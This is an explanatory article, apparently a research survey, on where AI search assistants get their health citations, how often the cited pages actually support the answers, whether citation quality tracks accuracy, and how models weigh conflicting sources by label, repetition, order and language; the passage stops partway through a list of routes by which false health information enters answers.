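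Academic counts that focus more closely on health are far lower. In the table above, social media, forums and video together received 8.2% of the links from AI Overviews. YouTube alone received 7.7%, which leaves about 0.5% for Reddit, Facebook and every other site in the category. The whole category received 1.5% of ChatGPT's links and 1.0% of Perplexity's. These tests came after Google's May 2026 change in favor of first-hand perspectives, so the low figure for AI Overviews isn't simply out of date.

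The other count comes from Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*. They turned posts from 20 advice and support communities on Reddit into short questions and gave 1,000 of them to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5. Only 18 of the 4,932 citations (0.4%) led to Reddit, even though each question came from someone who had chosen to ask there. But the tests used older models through the API, and only six of the 20 communities deal with health.

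The best current estimate is that forums receive about 1% or less of the links AI assistants give when people ask for factual information about mental health. No equally good count covers health as a whole. The mental health questions were like "What are the signs of OCD?" A question such as "What is it like to start taking lithium?" would probably bring up more forum posts, which would be appropriate.

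Some people get health answers made entirely from forum posts through Reddit's AI search feature, Reddit Answers. Goyal and colleagues ran 10,000 questions through it three times each. Within a discussion, Reddit Answers strongly favored comments with many votes and was less likely to pick comments written as personal experience.

The assistant then rewrote the comments it had picked. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the text in the quoted comments but only 0.06% in the answers. A mother's comment that "My son had a fever after the infusion" can become "Fever can follow an infusion", which sounds like a medical finding.

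### Country and language

Health advice often depends on where a person lives, because countries approve different drugs, recommend different vaccination schedules and have different emergency numbers. Zha and Chang therefore measured how many of the links in Google's overviews led to sources from the searcher's own country.

For searches in English, the share was 48.2% in Australia and 41.3% in the United Kingdom, but 11.5% in Singapore, 2.3% in India and 0.2% in Nigeria. A parent in Lagos who asks in English whether stem cells are approved for autism may well get an answer about American rules and might not notice.

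The share of local sources was much higher when the researchers searched in the local language. In South Korea, it rose from 2.7% for searches in English to 36.4% for the same searches in Korean. In Japan, it rose from 16.6% in English to 57.5% in Japanese.

The percentages are approximate. Outside the United States, the researchers identified local sources by the ending of their web address, such as ".ng" for Nigeria, so a Nigerian hospital with a ".com" address would count as foreign. They used a different rule for American sources, which makes comparisons with the United States particularly rough. These problems could make Nigeria's figure too low, but they can't explain why the researchers found so many more local sources with the same method when only the language changed.

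Links in a user's language may lead to sites from another country. In the mental health study, Nguyen and colleagues also asked three questions in six other languages. Only 11.3% of the links for Spanish questions led to web addresses from Spanish-speaking countries. Many others led to Spanish pages on US government sites such as MedlinePlus. Those pages may suit a Spanish speaker in Texas, but one of the three questions was about where to find help for suicidal thoughts, and American services are of limited use to someone in Peru. The testers were all in the United States, which may have increased the number of American links.

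ChatGPT and AI Overviews often cited no sources in some languages. ChatGPT gave no citations in 33% of its responses in Twi, a language of Ghana, and 23% of those in Japanese. AI Overviews gave none in 30% of the Hindi tests. Perplexity was much more consistent, averaging about nine to ten sources in every language.

Google showed an AI overview for roughly 90% of searches about common conditions but only about 42% of those about traditional Chinese medicine. Baidu showed overviews for traditional medicine more often, with an average of about one citation each. Baidu's answers were more supportive of the treatments than Google's and had clearer safety warnings.

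### Reading a citation count

Citation counts may include links that had nothing to do with the answer, because Google's system can add links after writing the text. Thirteen volunteers who tested Google's AI features for NHS Knowledge and Library Services, which supports health staff in England, found that some cited sources didn't seem to contribute anything substantial to the summary.

Nguyen and colleagues found even odder cases. In one, a question about anxiety medications returned Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise alongside a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic, presumably because the software was matching similar names. An irrelevant page from a hospital would be much harder to spot than the mayonnaise article, and it would improve the product's score in a count of reputable sources.

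A researcher could test whether a page affected an answer by removing the page from the model's input and generating the answer again. Developers can do this with their own systems, but outsiders can't do it with AI Overviews because Google controls the input.

Counting links also doesn't distinguish criticism from endorsement. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Some clinics claim that stem cells restore speech, but trials have not shown this," and links the first half to a clinic. In the Simon Fraser University figures, that would count as a link to a seller. Such cases don't seem to have been typical, since Snyder said that the chatbots presented information as "a sort of ground truth" with a small link. A link in a critical sentence can still do harm by sending a worried parent to the clinic's website, but that is a different failing from repeating the clinic's claims.

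In the surgical tests, Sidhu and colleagues found that 34% of Grok 3's references and 25% of those from DeepSeek's DeepThink mode were invented or irrelevant. Several imitated web addresses at institutions such as the Mayo Clinic, so software that sorted links by website name would have recorded them as excellent sources. Five of the nine chatbots and modes gave no invented or irrelevant references.

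The share of links that lead to treatment sellers is also different from the share of answers that contain such links. If 100 answers have ten links each and 4% of all the links lead to sellers, those 40 links could be spread over 40 answers or fill four answers completely. The first pattern would expose more people to a seller, but the second would give a few people nothing else to read, which is probably worse for them.

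Two people who ask the same question may get answers with different sources. The NHS testers found that the supporting references changed even when they ran the same question again, whereas Zha and Chang saw only minor differences when they repeated searches during May 2026. The NHS group was small and its testers chose many of their own questions, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A count can only indicate how likely a seller's page is to appear, so the parent still needs to check the links in the actual answer.

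## Are well-cited answers more accurate?

Agnoli and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well Google's AI Overviews cited their sources and how accurate they were. Overviews whose links supported their statements scored no better against physicians' criteria than overviews whose links didn't, and those with no links scored about the same. Other tests also suggest that accuracy and good citation are largely unrelated, although the measurements are less precise than their decimal places imply.

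### What the Google audit measured

HealthBench, which supplied the questions, has a separate list of physicians' criteria for each of its 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth from −10 to 10 points. An answer might earn 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose. The score is the total earned as a percentage of the points available.

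Agnoli and colleagues selected 3,611 English conversations about health problems that a medical professional could answer. Between September 16 and 18, 2026, they submitted the questions to Google and saved each overview along with the first five ordinary results, excluding videos. The overviews cited only 44.4% of those results, even though overviews with links had an average of 8.5 links each.

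The researchers then used software to score the pages' quality against the JAMA criteria and two of the HONcode principles. Ordinary results did better than the pages the overviews cited on four of the six criteria, but the gaps were small. The largest gap was for authority, which meant the page came from a qualified author or a recognized institution. On average, 64% of the ordinary results met that criterion, compared with 59% of the cited pages.

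A program called HallOumi compared statements with the pages cited for them. It found support for 47.1% of the statements it could check, or an estimated 56.7% after a correction for its errors. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews on physicians' criteria, and they earned 38.2% of the available points. In a separate check, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more closely than the physicians agreed with one another.

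That low score was mostly due to missing content, which accounted for 89% of the points the overviews lost on accuracy. Errors in what they did say accounted for the other 11%. The overviews did well on emergencies, recommending care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of the conversations that tested this.

The overviews' errors could be serious. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained at least one such claim. In one example, the mistake to avoid was recommending blood tests every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days.

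### How much of an answer do its links support?

HallOumi, an open-source program from the AI startup Oumi, estimates the probability that a passage supports a sentence. Agnoli and colleagues used it to check each statement against the readable pages cited beside it. They split the pages into overlapping chunks because many were too long to process at once. A sentence passed if the estimated probability was at least 50% for any chunk. A statement, usually a paragraph or a bullet point, passed if at least half of its factual sentences passed.

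The program could score only about half of the 24,060 statements. Another 20.8% were factual statements with no link, and counting those as unsupported would lower the support rate from 47.1% to about 33%. The rest were headings, conversational text, or statements the program couldn't score because a cited page was unreadable.

To estimate how often HallOumi was wrong, two people checked 100 statements by hand. They found support for 67, and the program agreed on 51 of those, a sensitivity of 76.1%. They found no support for the other 33, and the program agreed on 30, a specificity of 90.9%. HallOumi therefore missed real support more often than it reported support that wasn't there. A standard formula adjusts for this:

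corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With these figures, the corrected share of statements supported by their cited pages is (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or about 56.7%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction relies on only 100 statements. Even at the top of that range, the cited pages would fail to support nearly a third of the statements.

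Xu and colleagues got a much lower figure from trending searches they ran in March and April 2026. The searches produced 7,583 overviews, which a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split into separate claims. Of the 98,020 claims it checked, 11.0% lacked support. No cited page mentioned the claim for 7.0% of all claims checked, a page contradicted it for 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another for 1.4%. Health had the highest support rate of any subject, 94.8%, but only 74 of the overviews were about health.

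Differences in method probably account for much of the gap.

| | Agnoli and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Health questions averaging 44 words | Trending searches on all subjects, about half on sports |
| Pages checked for a claim | Those cited beside it | All those cited anywhere in the overview |
| Advice to the reader | Included | Left out |
| Claims whose only support is on an unreadable page | Set aside | Counted as unsupported |
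| Unsupported | 52.9%, or 43.3% after correction | 11.0% |

Suppose an overview says that the regulator hasn't approved stem cells for autism, but cites the clinic's price list for that sentence and the regulator's page for another. The sentence would fail Agnoli and colleagues' stricter check but pass Xu and colleagues' more generous one. The stricter check is closer to what happens when a parent clicks the nearest link, while the other would suit a parent who reads every cited page, which few people have time to do.

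Whether a study checks advice also matters a great deal for health answers. Xu and colleagues told their model not to extract advice, so their method would not have checked the unsupported instruction to keep a child awake after a bump on the head.

Harder questions explain less of the gap, since Agnoli and colleagues found that the support rate fell only from 52.2% for the simplest questions to 46.3% for the most complex. Xu and colleagues didn't read social media or video pages, which makes the two results look closer than they are. If those pages supported every claim they might have supported, their share of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%.

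The share of claims supported by their citations can change even when the answers stay the same. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 clinical questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to copy a supporting quotation for each claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied exact quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. When the researchers looked for better quotations in the guideline sections the model had read, the figure rose to 85.1%. The guidelines supported most of what the model wrote, but its quotations were often too narrow to show it.

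Results look worse for whole answers than for single claims because one unsupported statement is enough to make a whole answer fail. Using SourceCheckup, an automated test, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the responses from seven models. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, according to the summary in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). In Xu and colleagues' data, 89% of claims had support, but only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim.

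### Are the sources better than those in ordinary search?

Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews cite slightly worse pages than ordinary search shows, while Xu and colleagues found that they cite more credible websites. Both findings can be right because the two teams compared the overviews with different sets of search results.

Xu and colleagues compared the overviews with the whole first page of search results. Social media and video platforms received 41.4% of the links on the first page but only 14.2% of those in the overviews. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the overviews' sources averaged 0.732 and the first page's averaged 0.645. The overviews' smaller share of social media explains part of that difference. Agnoli and colleagues used only the top five results and excluded videos and social media threads, so this part of the difference couldn't appear in their comparison.

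Xu and colleagues also found an advantage over the full first page for health searches, so the subject of the searches doesn't explain the disagreement. Their rating scale may explain part of it. The scale rates entire websites, mainly on their credibility as news sources, and had no score for about 40% of the overviews' links. It is poorly suited to distinguishing a hospital's patient information from a commercial health article.

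Agnoli and colleagues' comparison also has a weakness. An overview with eight links has to include pages from outside the top five, so even if it cited all five top results, three weaker pages would lower its average quality. This can't fully explain the difference, because the overviews left out more than half of the top results, but it makes a small drop in quality less worrying. The change in publishers is more informative. Cleveland Clinic supplied 8.0% of the ordinary results and 4.7% of the overviews' sources, while WebMD's share rose from 1.4% to 2.0%.

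### Do better citations go with better answers?

Agnoli and colleagues tested this with rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The correlation between an overview's support rate and its accuracy was 0.01, and it was the same for the combined score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews without links scored 40.4% on the combined measure, and those with links scored 39.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

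The quality of the cited pages had little correlation with the score either (0.10 for the HONcode criteria and −0.05 for the JAMA criteria). The researchers suggest that the negative result may come from consumer health sites and blogs, which often name their authors whether or not the content is right.

These near-zero correlations are unlikely to be due to sampling chance, because they come from thousands of overviews. But measurement errors could still hide a real relationship. The average overview had only about 3.5 statements that HallOumi could score, so one wrong verdict could move an overview's support rate by nearly 30 percentage points. Random errors like this push correlations toward zero.

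The physicians' criteria also measure completeness, which grounding can't affect much. An overview that says only that stem cells aren't approved can be fully supported and still lose points for leaving out the infections. Most of the lost accuracy points came from omissions, so the study doesn't show whether supported sentences are more likely to be true than unsupported ones. To find that out, researchers would have to check the truth of each sentence separately.

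Length may obscure the relationship further. HealthBench's criteria were designed for chatbot answers somewhat longer than Google's overviews, and longer overviews tended to score slightly higher (correlation 0.14). If longer overviews also contained more unsupported statements, the extra points for length could cancel out any benefit from better grounding.

Overviews with and without links are hard to compare because they covered different mixes of questions. Links were missing more often for high-risk questions, which had higher scores on average, and for the most complex questions, which scored far below the simplest ones. These differences skew the comparison in opposite directions and may roughly cancel out, but matching questions by type would be fairer.

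HealthBench also differs from ordinary searching. According to *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), 37.5% of its questions ask about symptoms, compared with 12.0% in HealthSearchQA, a collection of common health searches. Only 7.7% seek general information about a health topic, compared with 83.4% in HealthSearchQA. Some HealthBench questions are also conversations with several turns, which Agnoli and colleagues joined into one long search. They therefore repeated the analysis on 1,714 single questions of 44 words or fewer. The correlation between grounding and the combined score rose to 0.06, which is detectable but still tiny.

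Studies of other products and subjects also find that accurate answers can have unreliable citations. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 reached expert level on a postgraduate orthopaedic exam, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented. These faulty references appeared in both right and wrong answers.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on unsolved biomedical research questions, examined citations that led to real papers. Depending on which of two AI judges checked them, 10.6% or 15.9% of those papers didn't support the claim. The researchers detected no association between these errors and whether the answer was otherwise well grounded, but they caution that this doesn't prove the two are independent. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support deeper in a paper.

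Two tests of Google's AI Overviews give the clearest sign that answers can become more accurate while their links support them less well. Oumi ran the same 4,326 general factual questions in October 2025 and February 2026, before and after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. But among the correct answers, the share whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a *New York Times* article reprinted by the *Miami Herald*. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

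A Google spokesperson objected that the benchmark contained errors and that its questions didn't reflect what people search for. These are good reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but weaker reasons to doubt the change between Oumi's two tests, since both used the same benchmark. None of the questions was chosen to test health advice.

### Why might links and accuracy come apart?

Agnoli and colleagues offer three explanations, all of which could be partly true. The simplest is that the web pages are out of date or don't reflect medical consensus. An overview that faithfully repeats the stem cell clinic's promises would be well grounded in its source but still inaccurate.

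Another possibility is that Gemini answers mostly from what it learned in training, so the retrieved pages have little influence. Oumi's results fit this explanation, because a newer model could know more answers without the pages. But the training data may have included many of the same pages, so a health site could have shaped an answer even if retrieving it again changed nothing.

The remaining explanation is that the links don't show what the model used. The system may write a response first and then look for pages that agree with it. A page found this way can still help check a claim, but it can make the response more accurate only if the system rewrites or removes sentences that fail the check.

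An older version of Gemini made this kind of search visible through its double-check feature. It first wrote an answer without sources. If the user asked for a check, it searched for similar content online and highlighted matching passages in green and possible conflicts in orange. In a test on questions about cancer drugs, *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* found high accuracy in both the green and the orange passages, so the color was a poor guide to accuracy. An orange passage could be correct if the web page it conflicted with was wrong.

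Even a citation that a model inserts while writing may not identify the source of a sentence. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) changed the activity of individual components in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, to see which ones affected whether a citation appeared in its answers to short factual questions. The model relied heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in the answer and the document. If larger models do this too, they may cite a page just because it contains a name that is also in the answer.

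The explanations call for different remedies. If the pages are poor, Google needs to retrieve better ones. If Gemini makes little use of the pages, better ones won't help until the model uses them. If the main problem is how the system attaches links, fixing it would make answers easier to check without making them more accurate.

### The same model with and without search

Agnoli and colleagues point out that their data can't separate these explanations. Doing so would require comparing Gemini's advice without retrieval to the overviews it writes with retrieved pages. If the two were equally accurate, the pages would be contributing little. Outsiders can't run this test exactly because Google uses a custom version of Gemini for overviews, but researchers have made similar comparisons with other models.

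*PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) used real questions from a pancreatic cancer helpline and criteria written by oncology fellows, who are doctors training in cancer care. It compared models with web search on and off for the 40 questions whose criteria required references. GPT-5's average score was 73.8% without search and 72.8% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 66.8% without search and 63.9% with it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

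Forty questions are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and both models are now old. Still, search should have had an advantage, since some of the points were for references. In the study, search sometimes pushed out useful information. For one question about clinical trials, a model explained the trial phases with search off but left them out with search on.

The study also shows that a model can cite well and score badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share of supportive links, 95.8%, of the three models whose links the researchers checked, but Claude models had the lowest scores among the commercial models, mainly because their answers were short. A high score didn't guarantee accuracy either, since OpenAI's o3 scored highest of all 22 models, at 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than OpenAI's GPT models.

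In a larger experiment, *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five older models with downloadable weights on ten sets of medical questions. The retrieved documents came from PubMed (a database of medical research), textbooks, Yahoo Answers and an online doctors' service. Retrieval usually changed scores by no more than one or two points. In most settings, the models scored about the same with expert and lay sources, which the researchers attribute to the models' limited ability to use what they retrieve.

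For open-ended questions, the main measure was how closely an answer's wording matched a reference answer, so "Stem cells are an approved treatment for autism" and "Stem cells are not an approved treatment for autism" would get similar scores. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem, and they show that retrieval often reduced accuracy. The average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82.8% to between 77.3% and 80.9%, depending on the documents.

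Nourbakhsh and colleagues cite more encouraging earlier work, a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues in which retrieval improved accuracy on medical questions by as much as 18%. Results for models without retrieval are also mixed. Agnoli and colleagues write that these models answer general health questions fairly well but struggle as questions become more complex, citing as part of the evidence a 2025 comparison of search engines and language models by Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada.

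Some systems built around retrieval now get high scores. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) reports that DR. INFO, an assistant for doctors that searches selected medical sources, scored 0.68 on the hardest HealthBench questions, compared with 0.40 to 0.46 for GPT-5 without such a search system. The two systems differ in more than retrieval, so the comparison does not show how much of DR. INFO's score comes from the documents it retrieves.

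Google says that search makes AI Overviews more accurate than Gemini alone. In Google's test, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time, while Oumi found errors in 9% of the overviews. The tests weren't identical, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of search, but it is consistent with Google's claim. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also found one substantial gain: PubMed documents helped most on a set of expert questions based on PubMed papers.

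Retrieval probably helps most when the documents contain something the model doesn't know. If a regulator changed its position on stem cells last week, Gemini can't have learned that in training and needs a current page. Advice about a child's bumped head has been in medical texts for years, so another page may add little. A benchmark with many questions about such long-established advice could show almost no average benefit from search, even if search is essential for questions about recent changes.

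## How does a model choose between sources that disagree?

A search can return documents that give incompatible answers to the same question, which is called a source conflict. Suppose a parent asks whether stem cell infusions are safe, and the model receives a clinic's passage calling them safe and a regulator's passage about infections. The model can report the disagreement, say that it can't tell, or answer as though one passage had settled the question.

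In experiments, models give weight to who published a passage, but also to things that have little to do with reliability, such as how often a claim appears in the input and whether it comes first.

### How much a source label counts

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, wanted to measure the effect of the source alone, so they invented both the facts and the sources. In a typical test, a model reads two tables about a fictional woman, Sarah Kim, that differ only in her date of birth. One is labelled "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", and the other with the name of an invented social media user. The model has to pick one of the dates. It can't have learned the right date or the registry's reputation in training.

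The researchers built 7,440 pairs like this and ran each in both orders, because many models favor whichever table comes first or last. They tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. The models date from 2024 or 2025 and have between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

Their metric compares the model's answers with and without source labels:

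source preference = P(answer, with labels) − P(answer, without labels)

Suppose a model gives each date a probability of 0.50 when the tables have no labels. With labels, the registry's date rises to 0.68 and the user's date falls to 0.32. The model's source preference for the registry is 0.68 − 0.50 = +0.18. Another model might give the registry's date a probability of 0.70 without labels and 0.72 with them. It would pick that date more often than the first model, but its source preference would be only +0.02.

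On average across all the pairs, every model preferred information with a source to information marked "No source available". The combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and individuals last, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.

The models also favored newspapers with large circulations and users with many followers. To check whether the models were just responding to big numbers, the researchers relabeled the circulation figures as article IDs, and the preference disappeared. Academic titles had a weak effect, so a "Dr." on the clinic's page might have little influence on a model's choice.

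This ranking may not help the parent choose between the regulator's page and the forum thread, because the test made government an easy choice. The researchers matched the invented agencies to the subject, and a civil registry is the best source for a date of birth. The sources also included no hospitals, medical journals or companies, so the ranking can't show whether a model would put a regulator above a clinic that sells the treatment. Source labels also have no effect if a product drops the publisher's name when it cuts pages into passages.

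*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano, pairs of articles with the same content but the names of different real publishers, and asked which was better. The models chose the article attributed to the New England Journal of Medicine in 96% of its comparisons when the articles were about health, but in only 19% when they were about computer vision. This difference is sensible because the best source depends on the claim.

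Other results were less sensible. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its handle on X. Models could similarly give less weight to a hospital's video channel if its name doesn't resemble the hospital's. The models also used follower counts inconsistently, so the clear preference for popular sources that Schuster and colleagues found may not extend to real publishers. However, the paired articles didn't contradict each other, so the test measured which source a model would recommend, not whose claims it would accept when sources disagree.

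### Stated preferences and the option not to answer

Asking a model about its preferences doesn't always reveal how it chooses between sources. Schuster and colleagues asked models questions such as which of two sources is more credible, and compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting tables. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the actual one but significantly stronger. In 38, the two were in opposite directions. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favored information from young people over information from old people, but rated old people as more credible when asked.

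Khan and colleagues also found that the match between stated and actual preferences varied widely between models. A company that wants to know how its health assistant treats clinics' pages therefore has to test it with conflicting passages rather than ask it to rank sources.

When two equally plausible tables disagree and neither has a source, the right response is that the question can't be answered. Schuster and colleagues added "Can't be answered" as a third option, and eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%. Qwen2.5-32B gave it the highest, 59.4%. Adding source labels made little difference for most models, and the source rankings stayed much the same.

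These low figures may not apply to current health assistants. The researchers measured the probability the models gave to a single answer symbol and did not let them reason first. An assistant that writes several paragraphs can tell the parent that the clinic and the regulator disagree, which is often better than choosing one source or refusing to answer.

### When a weak source repeats itself

The preference for government sources was easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues compared one government table with social media users in three ways and measured how far the preference moved from its baseline, where there was no repetition or majority.

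| What the model reads against the government table | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 0.34 |
| One table that names both users as its sources | 0.06 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 0.30 |

All 13 models switched from favoring the registry to favoring the user when they saw the user's table twice. A preference of +0.18 for the registry, for example, would become −0.12 if it moved 0.30 toward the user. The repeated text caused most of the shift. Agreement between two users in a single table had little effect, although it was better evidence, since one person repeating a claim adds nothing.

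Search makes this kind of repetition likely. The regulator usually publishes a statement once, but if a clinic publishes the same promise on its home page, in a press release and on three partner sites, several of the searches the model runs for the parent may return it.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but for most of them it didn't restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer with and without repetition. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to reduce this quantity:

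loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. The term weighted 0.2 keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to the teacher's. The term weighted 0.8 penalizes the student when a repeated table changes its answer. The researchers trained the student on examples whose only sources were newspapers and named people, then tested it on government agencies and social media users.

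The training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition from 0.33 to 0.07 when government sources competed with social media. When the government table competed with a table that had no source, the training cut the effect by 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference.

Training fixed less of the problem than those percentages suggest. Gemma-3-4B's preference for government sources over social media was only 0.03 before training and 0.09 after. If one repetition still lowers it by 0.07, the preference shrinks to about 0.02. The researchers acknowledge that removing duplicates before the model reads them would have worked just as well in this experiment, but they point out that this is harder in a realistic search system.

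Copied claims are often reworded. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found that repeated claims influence models' answers even when they are paraphrased. Openly conflicting evidence weakened this effect but didn't remove it, and larger models gave steadier answers. The passages in the test had no source labels.

### Two papers from one trial

A single medical trial can produce several papers. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models count such papers as separate evidence. In one test, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. They gave the model a report from a trial called STRIVE, then either a later analysis of STRIVE or a report from a separate trial, ARISE.

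When asked which paper came from a separate trial, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all 30 attempts across three medical topics. But when asked to weigh the evidence, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent support in all 15 attempts. It did not make this mistake with exact copies, which had misled the older models.

On two further topics, an instruction to group the papers by trial reduced GPT-5.5's errors from four in five attempts to none, and the model still gave weight to the separate trial. The same instruction did not help two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. The study covers too few topics to show how common the error is. But if eight of the twelve references on the clinic's page report on the same small trial, a model that counts papers will overrate the evidence in its answer to the parent.

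### Relevance, order, wording and language

An early experiment suggested that a passage's relevance to the question affects models' answers more than the quality of its evidence does. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein collected real web passages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and repeated this with many pairings. A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

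The researchers then edited the passages. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral either had no effect on the win rate or lowered it. Adding a line at the top stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. The title of the stem cell clinic's page nearly repeats the parent's question, so it could help the clinic both when the software retrieves the page and when the model reads it.

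These models, which included GPT-4 and Claude v1 Instant, are now very old. Similarity to the question strongly predicted a passage's win rate for every model except GPT-4, so the effect may be weaker in current models.

The order of the passages can affect a model's answer even when their content is identical. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) assembled 920 pairs of real web documents that gave opposite answers to 81 health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. Scientific evidence supported one document in each pair. The table shows the percentage of correct yes-or-no answers.

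| Model | No documents | Correct document first | Wrong document first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Meditron3-8B (medical) | 82.4 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.9 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

GPT-4o scored more than 13 percentage points lower when the wrong document came first. But Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better when the correct document came last, and the order hardly affected Meditron3-8B, so a developer would have to test each model before deciding where to put the best source.

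The accuracy figures somewhat overstate the ability of all the models. The correct answer was "no" in 73.5% of the pairs, so a program that always said "no" would score close to GPT-4o's result without documents. This imbalance can't explain the effect of order, because the questions and documents were the same both times.

A statement's wording can also affect whether a model accepts it, much as a source label can. Researchers at Mount Sinai tested 20 models with more than 3 million prompts containing false medical statements. According to Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements*, the models accepted statements in doctors' language more often than those in the style of social media. The test didn't compare conflicting documents, but it suggests that a treatment seller could gain credibility by writing like a hospital. It also qualifies the 2024 finding that style hardly matters, because a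 discharge note and a social media post differ far more than a neutral web page and a lively one.

When documents in two languages disagree, models also favor the one in the language of the question, as *Where's Waldo?* (2026) reports for English and five other languages. A parent who asks in Spanish could therefore get an answer based more on a clinic's page in Spanish than on an American regulator's page in English. The preference was minimal when the documents didn't conflict and the information was in only one language.

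### What the model already believes

Most health questions concern things a model has read about in training, so it may already have an answer that conflicts with the documents it is given. Small models can give too much weight to either one. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept a wrong answer in 66.5% of cases after reading a correct document, and gave up a right answer in 58.7% of cases after reading a misleading one. For Meditron3-8B, a version of the same model with extra medical training, the figures were 38.3% and 31.9% respectively.

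More capable models can follow documents that contradict basic knowledge. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment in real clinical trial reports with something else, such as a made-up word, a SIM card or mustard gas. They asked nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the "treatment" raised or lowered an outcome compared with the alternative.

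When given the trial reports, the models mostly repeated the original trial's conclusion, whatever the treatment was, and were less likely to answer "uncertain" than they were without the reports. Some identified a problem but explained it away. For example, one response suggested that "SIM card" might refer to a flat, absorbable material. Even when the researchers told the models to be skeptical, replacing the treatment named in a report raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points for every model.

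The question was about what the given studies showed, so a faithful summary was arguably a correct response. There was also no conflicting document that would have made the absurdity clear. A current assistant that finds both the regulator's warning and the clinic's claims has more information, but these results can't show how it would choose between them.

It might seem safest to build in a rule that the model should always believe its documents, or always believe its training. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, use decision theory to show why any fixed rule fails somewhere. In a simplified version of their argument, the documents and the model's training disagree and exactly one of them is right. Let *r* be the share of such cases in which the documents are right:

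- Always following the documents gives a correct answer with probability *r*.
- Always following the training gives a correct answer with probability 1 − *r*.
- A system that knows *r* can pick whichever is better and get max(*r*, 1 − *r*).

At *r* = 0.9, following the documents is right 90% of the time. At *r* = 0.3, it is right only 30% of the time, while following the model's training is right 70% of the time. A fixed mixture of the two rules does no better than the better of the two alone at any value of *r*. Measuring how much the documents and the training disagree doesn't help either, because the amount is the same whichever side is wrong. Pham and Tran conclude that a system needs separate evidence about each side and an estimate of how often the documents are right.

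For health questions, how much a model trusts its search results should depend on the subject. It should usually trust results about a child's bumped head over what it learned in training if hospitals and public bodies wrote most of them. It should give less weight to results about stem cells for autism if most come from clinics, even when five of them agree.

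## How does false health information get into AI answers?

A model can give false advice after reading nothing but accurate pages, so an error in an AI answer doesn't always come from a bad source. There are four main routes:

- **A false page:** the model repeats a mistake or an exaggeration from a page it retrieved.
- **A misread page:** the page is accurate, but the model misunderstands it or leaves out the context that made it true.
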